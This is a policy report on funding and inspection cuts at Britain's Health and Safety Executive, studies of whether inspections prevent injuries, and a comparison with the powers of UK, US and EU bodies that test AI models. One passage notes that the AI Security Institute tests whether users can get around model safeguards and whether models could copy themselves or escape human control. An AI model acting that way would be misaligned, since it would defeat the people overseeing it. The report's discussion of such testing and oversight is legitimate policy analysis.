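While HSE was recruiting for the Building Safety Regulator, its older divisions were still recovering from cuts that began in 2010. In that October's spending review, the coalition government decided to cut HSE's public funding by 35% by 2014/15. Five months later, ministers told HSE to inspect fewer workplaces. HSE now makes fewer than half as many planned inspections as it did before that instruction.

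### The decision to inspect less

In March 2011 the Department for Work and Pensions published *Good Health and Safety, Good for Everyone*, in which it told HSE to cut proactive inspections by a third. This meant about 11,000 fewer a year, leaving about 22,000. Proactive inspections are those HSE plans itself, not those it makes in response to an accident or complaint. The department also expected local councils, which cover most shops and offices, to make 65,000 fewer visits.

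HSE would keep inspecting construction sites, foundries, and waste and recycling plants, where the risks were high. It would stop planned visits to industries the department considered safer, such as clothing, light engineering and postal services. It would also stop planned visits to farms, quarries, hospitals and care homes. The department accepted that these were a concern, but thought inspection was unlikely to do much good there. Inspectors could still visit any of these workplaces after an accident or complaint.

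An understaffed regulator should not send inspectors to well-run clothing workshops, so part of this policy made sense whatever the budget. The decision about farms is harder to defend. HSM's *Latest annual work-related fatalities published* (2026) reports 8.09 deaths per 100,000 workers in agriculture, forestry and fishing in 2025/26, compared with 0.37 across all industries. HSE's figure for 1999/2000 works out at about 7.7, so the industry seems hardly safer than it was then.

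This doesn't show that inspections would have saved farmers' lives. Only 22 people died in the industry in 2025/26, so the rate can change a lot by chance. HSE has also run inspection campaigns on farms since 2011. Waste and recycling kept its planned inspections and still has the second-highest death rate, at 5.47.

### Funding, staff and inspections

Trade unions put HSE's government funding at £231 million in 2009/10 and £123 million in 2019/20, a fall of more than half after inflation. In the table below, the funding and staff figures from 2022/23 onwards come from HSE. The inspection figures for 2014/15 and 2023/24 come from *HSE is broke* (O'Neill, 2026), an article in the campaigning magazine Hazards. The amounts in 2024/25 prices are estimates based on the GDP deflator, the Treasury's usual measure of inflation.

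| Year | Government funding | In 2024/25 prices | Total staff | Inspectors and visiting staff | Other professionals and specialists | Planned inspections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009/10 | £231 million | About £335 million | About 3,700 | – | – | About 33,000 |
| 2014/15 | – | – | – | – | – | 20,200 |
| 2019/20 | £123 million | About £150 million | – | – | – | – |
| 2022/23 | – | – | 2,785 | 1,004 | 1,396 | – |
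| 2023/24 | £216 million | About £225 million | 2,922 | 976 | 1,607 | 14,700 |
| 2024/25 | £206 million | £206 million | 2,986 | 975 | 1,688 | 13,200 |
| 2025/26 | – | – | – | – | – | 14,927 |

Government funding for HSE was still nearly 40% lower in real terms in 2024/25 than in 2009/10, although it had risen by more than a third since 2019/20. Much of the increase paid for new work. HSE attributes the growth in its spending, from £245 million in 2020/21 to £310 million in 2024/25, to the Building Safety Regulator and to chemical regulation that the European Union used to handle. Between March 2023 and March 2025, HSE gained 292 professionals and specialists but lost 29 inspectors and visiting staff.

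HSE says it has saved more than £100 million since 2010/11, which is close to the £108 million fall in its yearly grant between 2009/10 and 2019/20. Fees from firms, including Fee for Intervention, replaced some of the lost grant, so not all of the savings came from greater efficiency.

HSE's staff totals for 2010 and 2025 cover different functions. The 2010 total includes the nuclear inspectors, who left when ONR became independent in 2014. ONR had about 500 staff a year later. The 2025 total includes the Building Safety Regulator, which had nearly 400 people working in it or supporting it that September. Excluding both groups, HSE's staff fell from about 3,200 to about 2,600, or by 19%, the same percentage as in the uncorrected totals.

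The true fall may be larger, because staff totals from before 2015 do not always include the laboratory's 400 or so people. The laboratory always belonged to HSE but kept separate accounts as an agency until that year. If the 2010 figure leaves them out, the corrected fall is about 28%. HSE therefore probably lost between a fifth and just over a quarter of the staff doing its older work, and more if the chemicals staff it has added since Brexit are also excluded. The departure of the Building Safety Regulator in January 2026 will reduce HSE's staff total again, although its other divisions lost nobody as a result.

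ONR's departure made much less difference to the grant, because the nuclear industry pays for nearly all of its regulation.

### Why inspections fell further than ministers planned

The 2011 policy would have left HSE making about 22,000 planned inspections a year. By 2024/25 HSE was making 40% fewer than that, so the policy accounts for only a little over half of the total fall.

HSE had aimed for 14,000 inspections in 2024/25 and gave two reasons for missing the target. It had started looking at health risks on every planned visit, which made visits slightly longer where inspectors found breaches. It also spent more time than planned on training inspectors, who had to learn about a wider range of health risks and industries.

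The number of inspections rose to 14,927 in 2025/26, according to HSE's provisional indicators. Bridges gives 14,997 from the later annual report, 14% more than the year before. The difference probably reflects HSE's final checks on its data. HSE made 3,018 inspections between October and December, 23% fewer than planned, and met the target only after making 5,311 in the last three months, more than a third of the year's total. Inspectors may have finished their training by then, but a target that counts visits also gives managers a reason to favour short ones towards the end of the year.

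The totals leave out planned inspections at chemical plants, offshore platforms and other major hazard sites, which HSE counts separately. HSE's chief executive, Sarah Albon, told MPs in February 2025 that it had moved resources to those sites as budgets tightened, according to the British Safety Council. The table therefore overstates the fall in HSE's inspections overall, but it is a fair guide to the fall at ordinary factories, workshops and building sites.

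O'Neill writes that the average worker is now unlikely to see an HSE inspector at work even once in a working lifetime, which is probably right. At the 2024/25 rate, HSE would make about 594,000 planned inspections in 45 years. Great Britain has about 34 million workers, so for all of them to see an inspector once, each inspection would have to reach about 57 people whom no other inspection had reached. Many inspected firms are smaller than that, and inspectors return to some of them. Council inspectors visit some of the other workplaces.

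### What a hiring freeze costs later

Albon also told MPs about a "significant period" a decade earlier when HSE could not recruit inspectors. A hiring freeze saves money immediately because staff who leave are not replaced. HSE's staff turnover was 9.5% in 2024/25, and at that rate an organisation that hired nobody for three years would lose about a quarter of its staff.

Replacing lost inspectors takes much longer, because experienced inspectors have to train the recruits instead of inspecting. Albon called this "a drain" on the productive work HSE could do. It explains why inspections can fall while the number of inspectors holds steady. Prospect found a sharp drop in the number of qualified inspectors per trainee, which suggests that the strain was severe.

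The loss of occupational physicians is harder to reverse, although much of the fall that Prospect reported may have come before 2010. The shortage matters more now because almost four-fifths of HSE's planned inspections in 2025/26 covered risks to health. An inspector can test an extraction fan without a doctor's help, but often needs medical knowledge to judge whether a cluster of breathing problems comes from the work, or whether a firm's health checks are good enough to find it.

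HSE still lists specialist recruitment among its main risks, although it now fills more of its vacancies. It filled 86% of advertised vacancies in 2024/25, up from 50%, and 92% the following year. In June 2024 it replaced 59 pay ranges with 17, partly to bring pay closer to the market rate for each discipline. It is also redesigning its training so that recruits with relevant experience can qualify sooner. These changes should help, but a new recruit does not replace the experience of someone who leaves after 20 years. Of the 278 people who left in 2024/25, 115 resigned, 62 retired and 58 moved to other government departments.

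### New duties for the same people

HSE took on new work while it was rebuilding. After Brexit it became responsible for overseeing more than 20,000 chemical substances on the British market and reviewing over 400 ingredients used in pesticides and biocides. The National Audit Office, which examines public spending for Parliament, reported in *Regulating after EU Exit* (2022) that HSE was struggling to recruit toxicologists for this work. HSE also had to set up the Building Safety Regulator, prepare for hydrogen and carbon storage, and give evidence to the Covid-19 inquiry.

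HSE received new money for its new duties, but could not always use it to hire the staff it lacked. For example, a toxicologist hired to assess weedkillers does not inspect foundries. New duties also take up the time of senior managers, lawyers and computer specialists. In January 2025 HSE paused a new online system for pesticide approvals because it did not have enough digital staff for all its projects. HSE's funding comes through three government departments, which Albon said "leads to complexities".

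In 2022 the House of Commons Work and Pensions Committee reported that HSE's enforcement notices about asbestos, one of its older duties, had fallen by 60% between 2011/12 and 2018/19. The committee called for more inspection and enforcement. In 2024/25 HSE visited 303 schools and 286 local authority offices and other premises to check how they managed asbestos, and about one in ten duty holders had failings serious enough for an improvement notice. Inspectors were therefore still needed in public buildings, even though the 2011 policy had ended planned visits to council-run schools. There is no matching figure from before the cuts, so this rate doesn't show whether asbestos management got worse while inspectors were away.

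### Money or willingness

An MP suggested to Albon that inspections had dropped by 30% while each one had become more expensive. She called this "partly accurate" and replied that HSE was concentrating on possible catastrophes, had made the efficiencies it planned, and would continue to become more productive, as it was already doing. The 14% increase in inspections the following year supports her forecast, though it only brought the number back to slightly above the 2023/24 level.

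HSE has also changed how it chooses its work. It used to choose which accidents to investigate mainly by how badly someone was hurt. It now gives more weight to the risk the accident revealed, and handles complaints from workers and the public in a similar way. This should help it catch a firm whose falling load narrowly missed somebody. Comparing the share of visits that find a serious breach with the share before 2011 would be a better test of the change than counting inspections, which cannot show whether it works.

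O'Neill blames HSE's leaders as well as its budget, arguing that they chose a light-touch approach instead of defending regulation. O'Neill points out that HSE rejects calls to act on sexual harassment at work, almost never takes enforcement action over stress, and has refused to adopt a silica dust limit six times stricter than the present one. According to the article, unions nominated only two of the 11 non-executive members of HSE's board, and the Trades Union Congress no longer has a guaranteed seat.

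These complaints are serious, but they concern what HSE chooses to regulate more than what the cuts did. A better-funded HSE might still have left harassment to other bodies. The two causes are hard to separate because the same ministers cut the budget and asked for fewer inspections. Pressure for lighter regulation has outlasted those ministers. In March 2026 the Trades Union Congress declined to join a government taskforce on health and safety regulation because the government wanted to cut the burden on business by 25%.

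### Does inspection prevent injuries?

The harm done by 20,000 fewer inspections a year depends on how much an inspection improves safety. Researchers cannot measure this simply by comparing inspected firms with uninspected ones, because regulators choose more dangerous firms to inspect. A firm that has just had a bad accident will also tend to do better the following year, whether or not it is inspected.

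California's data avoid this problem because its safety regulator randomly chose some of the workplaces it inspected in dangerous industries from 1996 to 2006. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 similar ones that the regulator could have picked but did not, using workers' compensation claims to measure injuries.

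Injury rates at the inspected workplaces fell by 9.4% compared with the others, and the cost of injuries fell by 26%. The researchers found no sign that inspection reduced jobs or sales or put firms out of business. The larger fall in cost suggests that the drop in injuries did not come from managers discouraging claims after an inspection. Workers can more easily be talked out of claiming for a sprained wrist than for a crushed hand, so discouraging claims would probably have reduced their number by more than their cost.

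A second study by the same three researchers, *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (2023), examined a programme in which the federal safety regulator, OSHA, allocated some inspections at random among workplaces with high injury rates. Each inspection prevented an average of 2.4 serious injuries over five years. This was a 9% reduction, almost the same as in the first study, which used a separate programme with random selection.

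The second study also gives the best available test of HSE's argument about targeting. It estimated that OSHA could have prevented more than twice as many injuries with the same number of inspections if it had chosen the workplaces where a visit would prevent the most injuries. Choosing the workplaces with the most expected injuries would have worked nearly as well. Better targeting can make up for a large cut in inspections. But HSE's planned inspections fell by 60% between the 2011 decision and 2024/25, so each remaining visit would have to prevent two and a half times as many injuries as before, slightly more than the best improvement that seemed possible in the American programme. HSE was also already choosing its visits by risk before 2011, which left it less room to improve.

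Reviews of the wider research are more cautious. In *Occupational safety and health enforcement tools for preventing occupational diseases and injuries*, Mischke and colleagues (2013) concluded from the 23 studies that met their criteria that inspections reduce injuries in the long term but not the short term. They were uncertain about the size of the effect because most of the evidence was weak. None of the studies measured workers' exposure to dust, noise or chemicals, so HSE has little research on how well its inspections reduce the health risks that most of them now cover.

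*A systematic literature review of the effectiveness of occupational health and safety regulatory enforcement* (Tompa et al., 2016) found strong evidence that inspections ending in a penalty reduce injuries. Inspections without a penalty seemed to have little or no effect. This could matter a lot in Britain, where most visits do not end in a notice and inspectors cannot impose fines. A bill under Fee for Intervention may have some of the same effect as a penalty, but the reviewed studies did not test this.

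Inspections may also influence firms that aren't inspected. In *Regulation by Shaming* (2020), Johnson studied press releases that OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator, issued about workplaces with large fines. Other workplaces nearby in the same industry then broke fewer rules, and OSHA would have needed 210 extra inspections to achieve the same improvement as one press release. HSE already publishes its prosecutions, and this publicity can improve compliance on a small budget, but HSE still needs inspectors to find the cases worth publicising.

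### Why national figures cannot settle it

Deaths at work have continued to fall since the cuts. There were 495 in 1981, 217 in 2005/06 and 126 in 2025/26. HSE says the latest total is provisionally the lowest for any year outside the pandemic. It originally reported a lower figure, 124, for 2024/25, so it seems to have revised that upwards since. Deaths fell by about 3.4% a year between 1981 and 2005/06 and by about 2.7% a year over the next two decades. This small slowdown could have many causes, including the changing mix of industries.

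By a rough calculation, the effect of fewer inspections would be too small to see in these totals. Suppose each of the 20,000 inspections lost each year would have reached a workplace of 30 people and reduced injuries there by 9.4% for five years, as the Californian study might suggest. At any time, about 100,000 workplaces with three million workers would have been safer. That is about 9% of all workers, so injuries across the country would have been about 0.8% lower.

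In 2025/26 that would have meant about one fewer death and about 5,700 fewer injuries. One fewer death would not be detectable, because chance alone typically moves a total of 126 deaths by about 11 in either direction. Workers reported 688,000 injuries in a national survey (Ingham 2026, *Workplace injuries and ill health cost Great Britain £24.6bn a year*). The survey estimate rose by 76,000 between 2023/24 and 2024/25, so a change of 5,700 would not be detectable either.

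An effect too small to see in national statistics may still be worth paying for. HSE estimates that injuries at work cost Britain £6.9 billion a year. A reduction of 0.8% would be worth about £57 million, or nearly £2,900 for each inspection. That is about what HSE charges under Fee for Intervention for 15 hours of an inspector's time, and many visits need less than that. The true benefit could be several times larger if inspectors choose dangerous workplaces, or close to nothing if visits without a penalty achieve little.

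The fall in inspections can hardly explain much of the rise in work-related stress, because HSE rarely enforced the law on stress before or after the cuts, according to O'Neill. O'Neill still suggests the fall as a possible reason for the increase in work-related illness as a whole. In 2024/25, 1.9 million people had an illness that they said work had caused or made worse, and 964,000 of them had stress, depression or anxiety.

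The next year, 2025/26, inspections rose by 14%, while the number of people with work-related illness fell to 1.8 million and the number with stress, depression or anxiety fell to 891,000. By the same reasoning, HSE could claim credit for these falls, with as little justification. The estimates come from people's own reports, which also depend on how willing they are to talk about mental illness and attribute it to their jobs. HSE noted in 2025 that rates of work-related illness were still above their pre-pandemic level in 2018/19, but by then its inspections had already been falling for years.

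International comparisons are not much help in judging the effect of the cuts. Britain is among the safest places to work in HSE's latest comparison with 35 other countries, but it was already among the safest in Europe before 2010, when HSE had far more money and made far more inspections.

The yearly death total also leaves out disease, the largest cause of death from work. HSE's *Work-related fatal injuries in Great Britain, 2026* (2026) excludes it from the count, along with most road, air and sea accidents. HSE estimates that about 12,000 people a year die from lung diseases linked to past exposure at work, almost 100 times the number killed in accidents. Mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos, killed 2,146 people in 2024, many of whom had breathed in the fibres before the 1980s. If fewer visits since 2011 have allowed more workers to breathe in silica or asbestos dust, most of the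 resulting deaths will come decades from now.

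## What AI institutes can examine and what they can order

HSE kept its legal powers through the cuts after 2010 but had fewer people to use them. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has plenty of technical staff for its size but no such powers. It cannot make a company hand over a model, answer a question or delay a release. In June 2026, the US government used export controls to force a company to withdraw two models, but the US centre that tests models does not run those controls. The European Union has combined testing with legal powers, though it has been able to enforce its rules only since August 2026.

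### Britain's institute

The AI Security Institute (AISI) opened in November 2023. It describes itself on its website as a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), so it has no separate legal existence, and ministers can change its work or its leaders without going to Parliament. AISI reports funding of £66 million a year, about a fifth of what HSE spends, and more than 100 technical staff. It also has priority access to public computing facilities worth over £1.5 billion.

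AISI's researchers test models before and after release. They measure how much a model could help someone carry out a cyber attack, and how easily a user can get around its safeguards. They also study whether models behave as their developers intended, and whether a model could copy itself or escape human control. AISI had tested more than 30 advanced models by the summer of 2026, according to DSIT (2026). *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits this work with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before release. AISI can only report what it finds to the developer, which decides what to do about each vulnerability, whereas an HSE inspector who finds an unguarded lathe can order the owner to stop using it.

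AISI pays less than AI companies but more than HSE. In 2025 it advertised technical jobs at up to about £145,000, combining a civil service salary with a technical allowance. HSE's highest advertised rate for a specialist inspector in 2026 was £77,003. Like HSE, AISI recruits from the industry it examines. Its chief scientist previously led teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Jade Leung, who had also worked at OpenAI, stepped down as chief technology officer at the end of September 2026 and became vice-chair (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026). By November AISI had two directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell.

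Andy Burnham's government took over AI policy in July 2026, and Burnham gave the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, a seat at the cabinet table. In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) compared AISI's task with that of the factory inspectors of 1833. Parliament had already passed laws to protect children in the mills, but the laws achieved little because the state could not enforce them. The comparison supports giving AISI more power, since the factory inspectors could enter a mill without its owner's consent.

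Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary" but did not promise AISI its own powers. The nearest proposal concerns the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which the government introduced in November 2025 to protect essential services such as hospitals and utilities. According to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), ministers will consider using the bill and the wider rules around it to have serious AI incidents and near misses reported. These reports would help the government learn from failures but would not give AISI's researchers access to a model before its release. Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that making such access compulsory would need legislation.

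### Seventeen days without early access

In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give AISI their new models until US agencies had reviewed them. It said this was because they are American companies, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). According to the Russian newspaper Kommersant's *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026), the companies did not object, and Anthropic restricted AISI's access to its new model, Claude Mythos 5.1.

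The US government then changed its position. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) cites a Telegraph report of 11 October that developers could again share models with AISI before release. The interruption had lasted 17 days. On 12 October the British government announced that AISI was evaluating the latest models.

Seventeen days is a long time in this kind of testing, which may have to fit into the few weeks between the end of a model's training and its release. AISI had access agreements with all the major developers, which DSIT had listed among the year's achievements in July, but the agreements did not protect it. A British law might not have protected it either. A company that faced a British order to share a model and an American request to withhold it might have obeyed the government with more power over its business.

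### The United States: testing in one office, orders from another

The American counterpart of AISI is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. It tests models before release if the developer agrees, and OpenAI and Anthropic have submitted models since 2024, according to the James Madison Institute, a think tank. CAISI has no power to require a test or to act on a bad result.

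In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order calling for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, as Lawfare explained in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026).

On 12 June, without waiting for the framework, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's two most advanced models, Claude Mythos 5 and the publicly available Claude Fable 5. Export controls restrict the supply of sensitive technology to foreigners. The Brennan Center (2026), a legal research institute, describes the order as a chaotic ban on foreigners using Fable 5. Anthropic withdrew both models, presumably because it could not reliably separate foreign users from American ones. According to PYMNTS's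 *White House Signals Hands-On Approach to Oversight of AI Systems*, the government lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed to add guardrails against misuse of Fable 5's hacking abilities. The models returned on 1 July.

Less than two weeks after the order against Anthropic, the White House asked OpenAI to release its next model, GPT-5.6, only to partners the government had approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the US government had asked a company to restrict a model before its launch. A source quoted in Gold's *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release* said that OpenAI and the administration considered the model on a par with Mythos. OpenAI had not planned any restriction, but it agreed. It probably felt more pressure to do so than the word "voluntary" implies, because it had just seen what could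 happen to a company's models without an agreement.

By August the administration had a draft framework, which it showed to companies but did not intend to publish (Fortune, 2026). That month The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* cited a CNBC report that Anthropic and OpenAI also needed government approval for the partners they gave early access. The White House maintained that participation was voluntary, but the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* disputes this, and Lawfare reached much the same view.

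If this is licensing, it lacks most of what makes HSE's version predictable. An offshore operator can read the regulations its safety case must satisfy, and a firm that receives a prohibition notice can take it to a tribunal. The AI companies have seen the framework, but outsiders cannot tell whether officials apply the same standard to each company. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, complained of an "opaque, almost vibes-based system" and said the government had not hired the experts it needed (PYMNTS). The remark about experts may be too sweeping, since Khan served the previous administration and CAISI does employ people who test models. It is unclear how far CAISI's tests influenced either decision in June.

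The James Madison Institute argues that the government does not need coercive powers, because companies already submit their models for testing. The June interventions count against this argument, because companies were already giving CAISI their models and officials still thought they needed an order to deal with Mythos and Fable. The export controls also worked quickly, much like a prohibition notice, and required no new law.

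The Trump administration's pre-release review covers only closed models, which their developers keep under tight control, according to TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review 'closed' AI models before release* (2026). It leaves out open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In cyber tests, the AI Security Institute (AISI) found that two recent open-weight models performed about as well as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. Holding back a closed model may therefore delay the spread of a dangerous ability by only a few months. AISI can test an open-weight model without permission once it is released, but by then anyone can download it.

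On 29 September Trump and the leaders of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a further voluntary accord. The companies promised internal controls, an independent external auditor to check them, and a board committee to read the auditors' reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The accord states that it may make sense to turn these steps into law over time.

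### The European Union's AI Office

The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks, under the EU's AI Act of 2024. Since 2 August 2025, companies have had to document their models, and the developers of the most powerful ones have also had to test for serious risks, reduce them and report serious incidents. The Commission can enforce these duties from 2 August 2026. Models on the market before August 2025 must comply by August 2027.

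The Commission can start by requiring a company to supply documents and information. If these are not enough to tell whether the company is complying, or if a model may pose a serious risk across the EU, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The company must then give access to the model and, if asked, its source code. The Commission can also require the company to reduce a risk, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw it from the EU market.

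A company that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum is €300 million. The EU Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase a fine.

These powers resemble HSE's more closely than anything in Britain or the United States, but the Commission is likely to use them more slowly. An HSE inspector can stop a machine during a visit, whereas the Commission normally has to gather information, evaluate the model and hear the company's side first. Companies also don't need the AI Office's approval before releasing a model, so its investigators may get access after the public does. In 2025 the office had more than 125 staff, many of whom worked on research funding and industrial policy.

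| Function | HSE | UK AISI | US CAISI | EU AI Office and Commission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entry and information | Inspectors can enter workplaces and take documents and samples | Only what developers agree to share | Only what developers agree to share | Can demand documents, model access and source code; the Act's rules on these models give no right to enter offices |
| Compelled answers | From anyone with relevant information | None | None | From the company |
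| Stop orders | Prohibition notice, which can take effect at once | None | None, but the Commerce Department can apply export controls | Can require a company to restrict or withdraw a model |
| Penalties | Prosecution, with unlimited fines and prison | None | None of its own | Fines of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million |
| Own laboratory | Buxton | In-house researchers and public computing | In-house testing | In-house evaluation, with outside experts |
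| Fees | Hourly charges | None; taxpayers fund it | None; taxpayers fund it | None under the Act |

### What companies let outsiders see

Non-governmental organisations also examine AI companies. METR, an independent non-profit that evaluates AI models, has no legal powers, but some companies give it access to internal data. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It thought most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research.

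Readers cannot check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the details could help other developers speed up, which is plausible because the assessment was about what makes AI research go faster. METR's staff had seen the evidence, and Anthropic did not control their conclusions. The same month, METR publicly criticised the company's August risk report for understating the acceleration.

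HSE also has to keep companies' secrets, but if it disagrees with a chemical company about a corroded pipe, it can take the evidence to a tribunal or court. METR can publish its disagreement with Anthropic, but it can't show the public the evidence Anthropic has redacted or take the dispute to anyone with the power to settle it.

Voluntary access also depends on employees who are willing to talk. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". According to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, October 2026), the company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its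 own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how the communication with METR was done, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that the way OpenAI communicated the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Nobody outside OpenAI can tell from these accounts who is right. A company has to be able to protect secrets, and an employee could break a reasonable rule while talking to a legitimate evaluator. But if METR had an HSE inspector's power to require answers, refusing to answer would be an offence, and an employer could hardly call answering a breach of trust. Researchers who talk to METR have only their employer's permission, and they may disagree with the employer about what it covers.

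### AI under existing British law

HSE already regulates AI that could hurt people at work. The general duties in the 1974 Act apply to a warehouse robot that steers itself just as they do to a forklift truck with a driver. In its published approach to AI, HSE expects employers to assess the risks of any use of AI that affects health and safety. They must reduce those risks, including the risk of hacking, so far as is reasonably practicable.

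If the robot keeps driving at people, an inspector can prohibit its use without knowing how its software works. The inspector would find it harder to act on a program that sets the pace of work in the same warehouse and gradually injures workers' backs. They would have to show that the pace caused the risk, and might need the software supplier's help to explain how the program set it. There are also few recognised standards for AI at work, and under HSE's enforcement model a lack of such standards usually leads to weaker action.

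The Act applies less clearly to companies that develop AI models. Designers and suppliers have duties for articles used at work, which would cover the robot but probably not a general-purpose model that an office uses over the internet. On a broad reading, an employer's duty under section 3 to people it does not employ might cover a developer in London whose model helped somebody attack a hospital. Prosecutors do not seem to have tried this argument, and it would not apply to models developed entirely abroad.

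ONR has more control over AI in its own industry, because a nuclear operator must justify important changes to a plant before making them. It has used pilots to work out what a good justification would contain. One was a regulatory sandbox, set up with the Environment Agency, where regulators, nuclear companies and AI specialists discussed possible uses of AI before anyone applied to introduce them. ONR then worked with the Canadian and American nuclear regulators on a joint paper, *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024). The paper recommends judging an AI system partly by how much it can do without a person and how serious the consequences of failure would be. An operator would therefore need much stronger evidence to introduce a program that controls a reactor's cooling than one that sorts maintenance records.

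## Applying the HSE design to AI: what fits and what does not

A nuclear operator in Britain has to justify an important new AI system to the Office for Nuclear Regulation before installing it, but the company that developed the AI needs no permission to release it. In late 2026 several MPs and the head of the Secret Intelligence Service called for independent checks before release, but ministers resisted making them compulsory.

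*Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, identifies ten gaps in Britain's arrangements for AI safety. For example, the government has no legal right to examine a model and no power to stop its release, and companies do not have to report incidents. The committee also thought Britain might need a statutory duty on AI developers to prevent harm, which would work much like the general duties in the 1974 Act. Parliament could copy HSE's combination of duties, technical staff and powers in several ways.

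### Three designs

The simplest design gives the AI Security Institute (AISI) legal powers. ControlAI, a campaign group, proposes making AISI an independent regulator that could enforce safety standards for the most advanced models. It also wants the equivalent US institute to leave the Commerce Department and become a regulatory agency. The main reason for adding powers, which Ritchie gives in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, is that AISI can advise a developer to reduce a serious risk but cannot make it do so.

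A laboratory could instead serve a separate regulator. The Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, once proposed a secure public laboratory called Sentinel, which would become the "brain" of an international regulator, according to the forum post *Tony Blair Institute AI safety work*. The institute's *Getting the UK's legislative strategy for AI right* accepts that Britain may eventually need a regulator for advanced AI, but notes disagreement about creating one while the science is immature. Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest an arrangement without a regulator, in which AISI would help set requirements for private testing firms, which the national accreditation service would certify.

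The remaining option is a new regulator with its own technical staff. In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), the Joint Committee on Human Rights complains that no single body coordinates AI regulation and that developers can pass liability to less powerful companies that use their systems. Woollacott's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* (2026) reports that the committee wants a new oversight body covering the whole supply chain. The committee was mainly concerned with discrimination, privacy and redress, so this body would need expertise that AISI's security researchers may not have.

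### Candour, recruitment, speed and independence

Companies can talk fairly freely to AISI because it cannot punish them. If the same researchers could stop a release, a company's lawyers would want to check every answer. Separating the laboratory from the regulator would help only if the law limited what the laboratory could pass on, and a laboratory that discovered a serious danger could hardly keep it secret. A new regulator would have to build its relationships with companies from nothing.

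However, companies are already selective about what they reveal. On 30 November, Liam Byrne, chair of the business committee, raised Anthropic's redaction of an evaluator's evidence with the prime minister (transcript in Byrne, 2026, *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*). A power like HSE's to compel answers, while protecting the person who gives them, would help under any of the designs.

AISI recruits well even though companies pay more. Some of its researchers might leave if their work became mostly drafting notices and preparing for court. AISI could avoid this by hiring inspectors and lawyers for the legal work, much as HSE divides work between generalists and specialists. A new regulator would compete with AISI for the same few experts, as ONR competed with HSE once ONR could set its own pay.

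It would also take longest to set up. Nearly four years passed between the announcement of the Building Safety Regulator and its first decisions on building work, and AISI is only three years old. A laboratory serving a separate regulator could begin testing at once, but every decision would involve two organisations. Relying on borrowed specialists caused much of the Building Safety Regulator's delay. If Britain needs enforceable powers within about two years, converting AISI is probably the only realistic choice.

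Moving quickly would make enforcement somewhat less independent unless Parliament also took AISI out of its ministry, because ministers who want AI companies to invest in Britain could influence it. Companies can influence enforcement too. According to SCL, a society for technology lawyers, a House of Lords committee warned in 2024 of a "real and growing" risk of regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees.

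A recent appointment shows how close government and AI companies are. Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, took a lobbying role at Anthropic while intending to remain chair of ARIA, a public research funding agency. In a letter to the AI minister, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons science committee, called this a clear conflict of interest. A separate regulator could question a laboratory that had grown too close to companies, but the regulator and the laboratory might recruit from the same companies and share the same assumptions.

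### "Reasonably practicable" without a probability

Under a duty like HSE's, a developer would have to adopt a safeguard unless its cost was grossly disproportionate to the risk it removed. Suppose a safeguard costs £100 million, mostly by delaying a launch, and reduces the chance of an attack that would kill 10,000 people. At HSE's value of £2,264,000 for each death prevented and with a disproportion factor of 10, the developer would have to adopt the safeguard if it reduced that chance by at least 1 in 2,264.

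One expert might estimate the cut at 1 in 100 and another at 1 in a million. The most the developer would have to spend would be £2.26 billion on the first estimate and £226,400 on the second. Experts do disagree this much about the basic questions. *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Rough, 2026), describes continuing disputes about what the risks are and how likely they are. AISI told the prime minister in November that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it, but that it remained "highly uncertain" about this.

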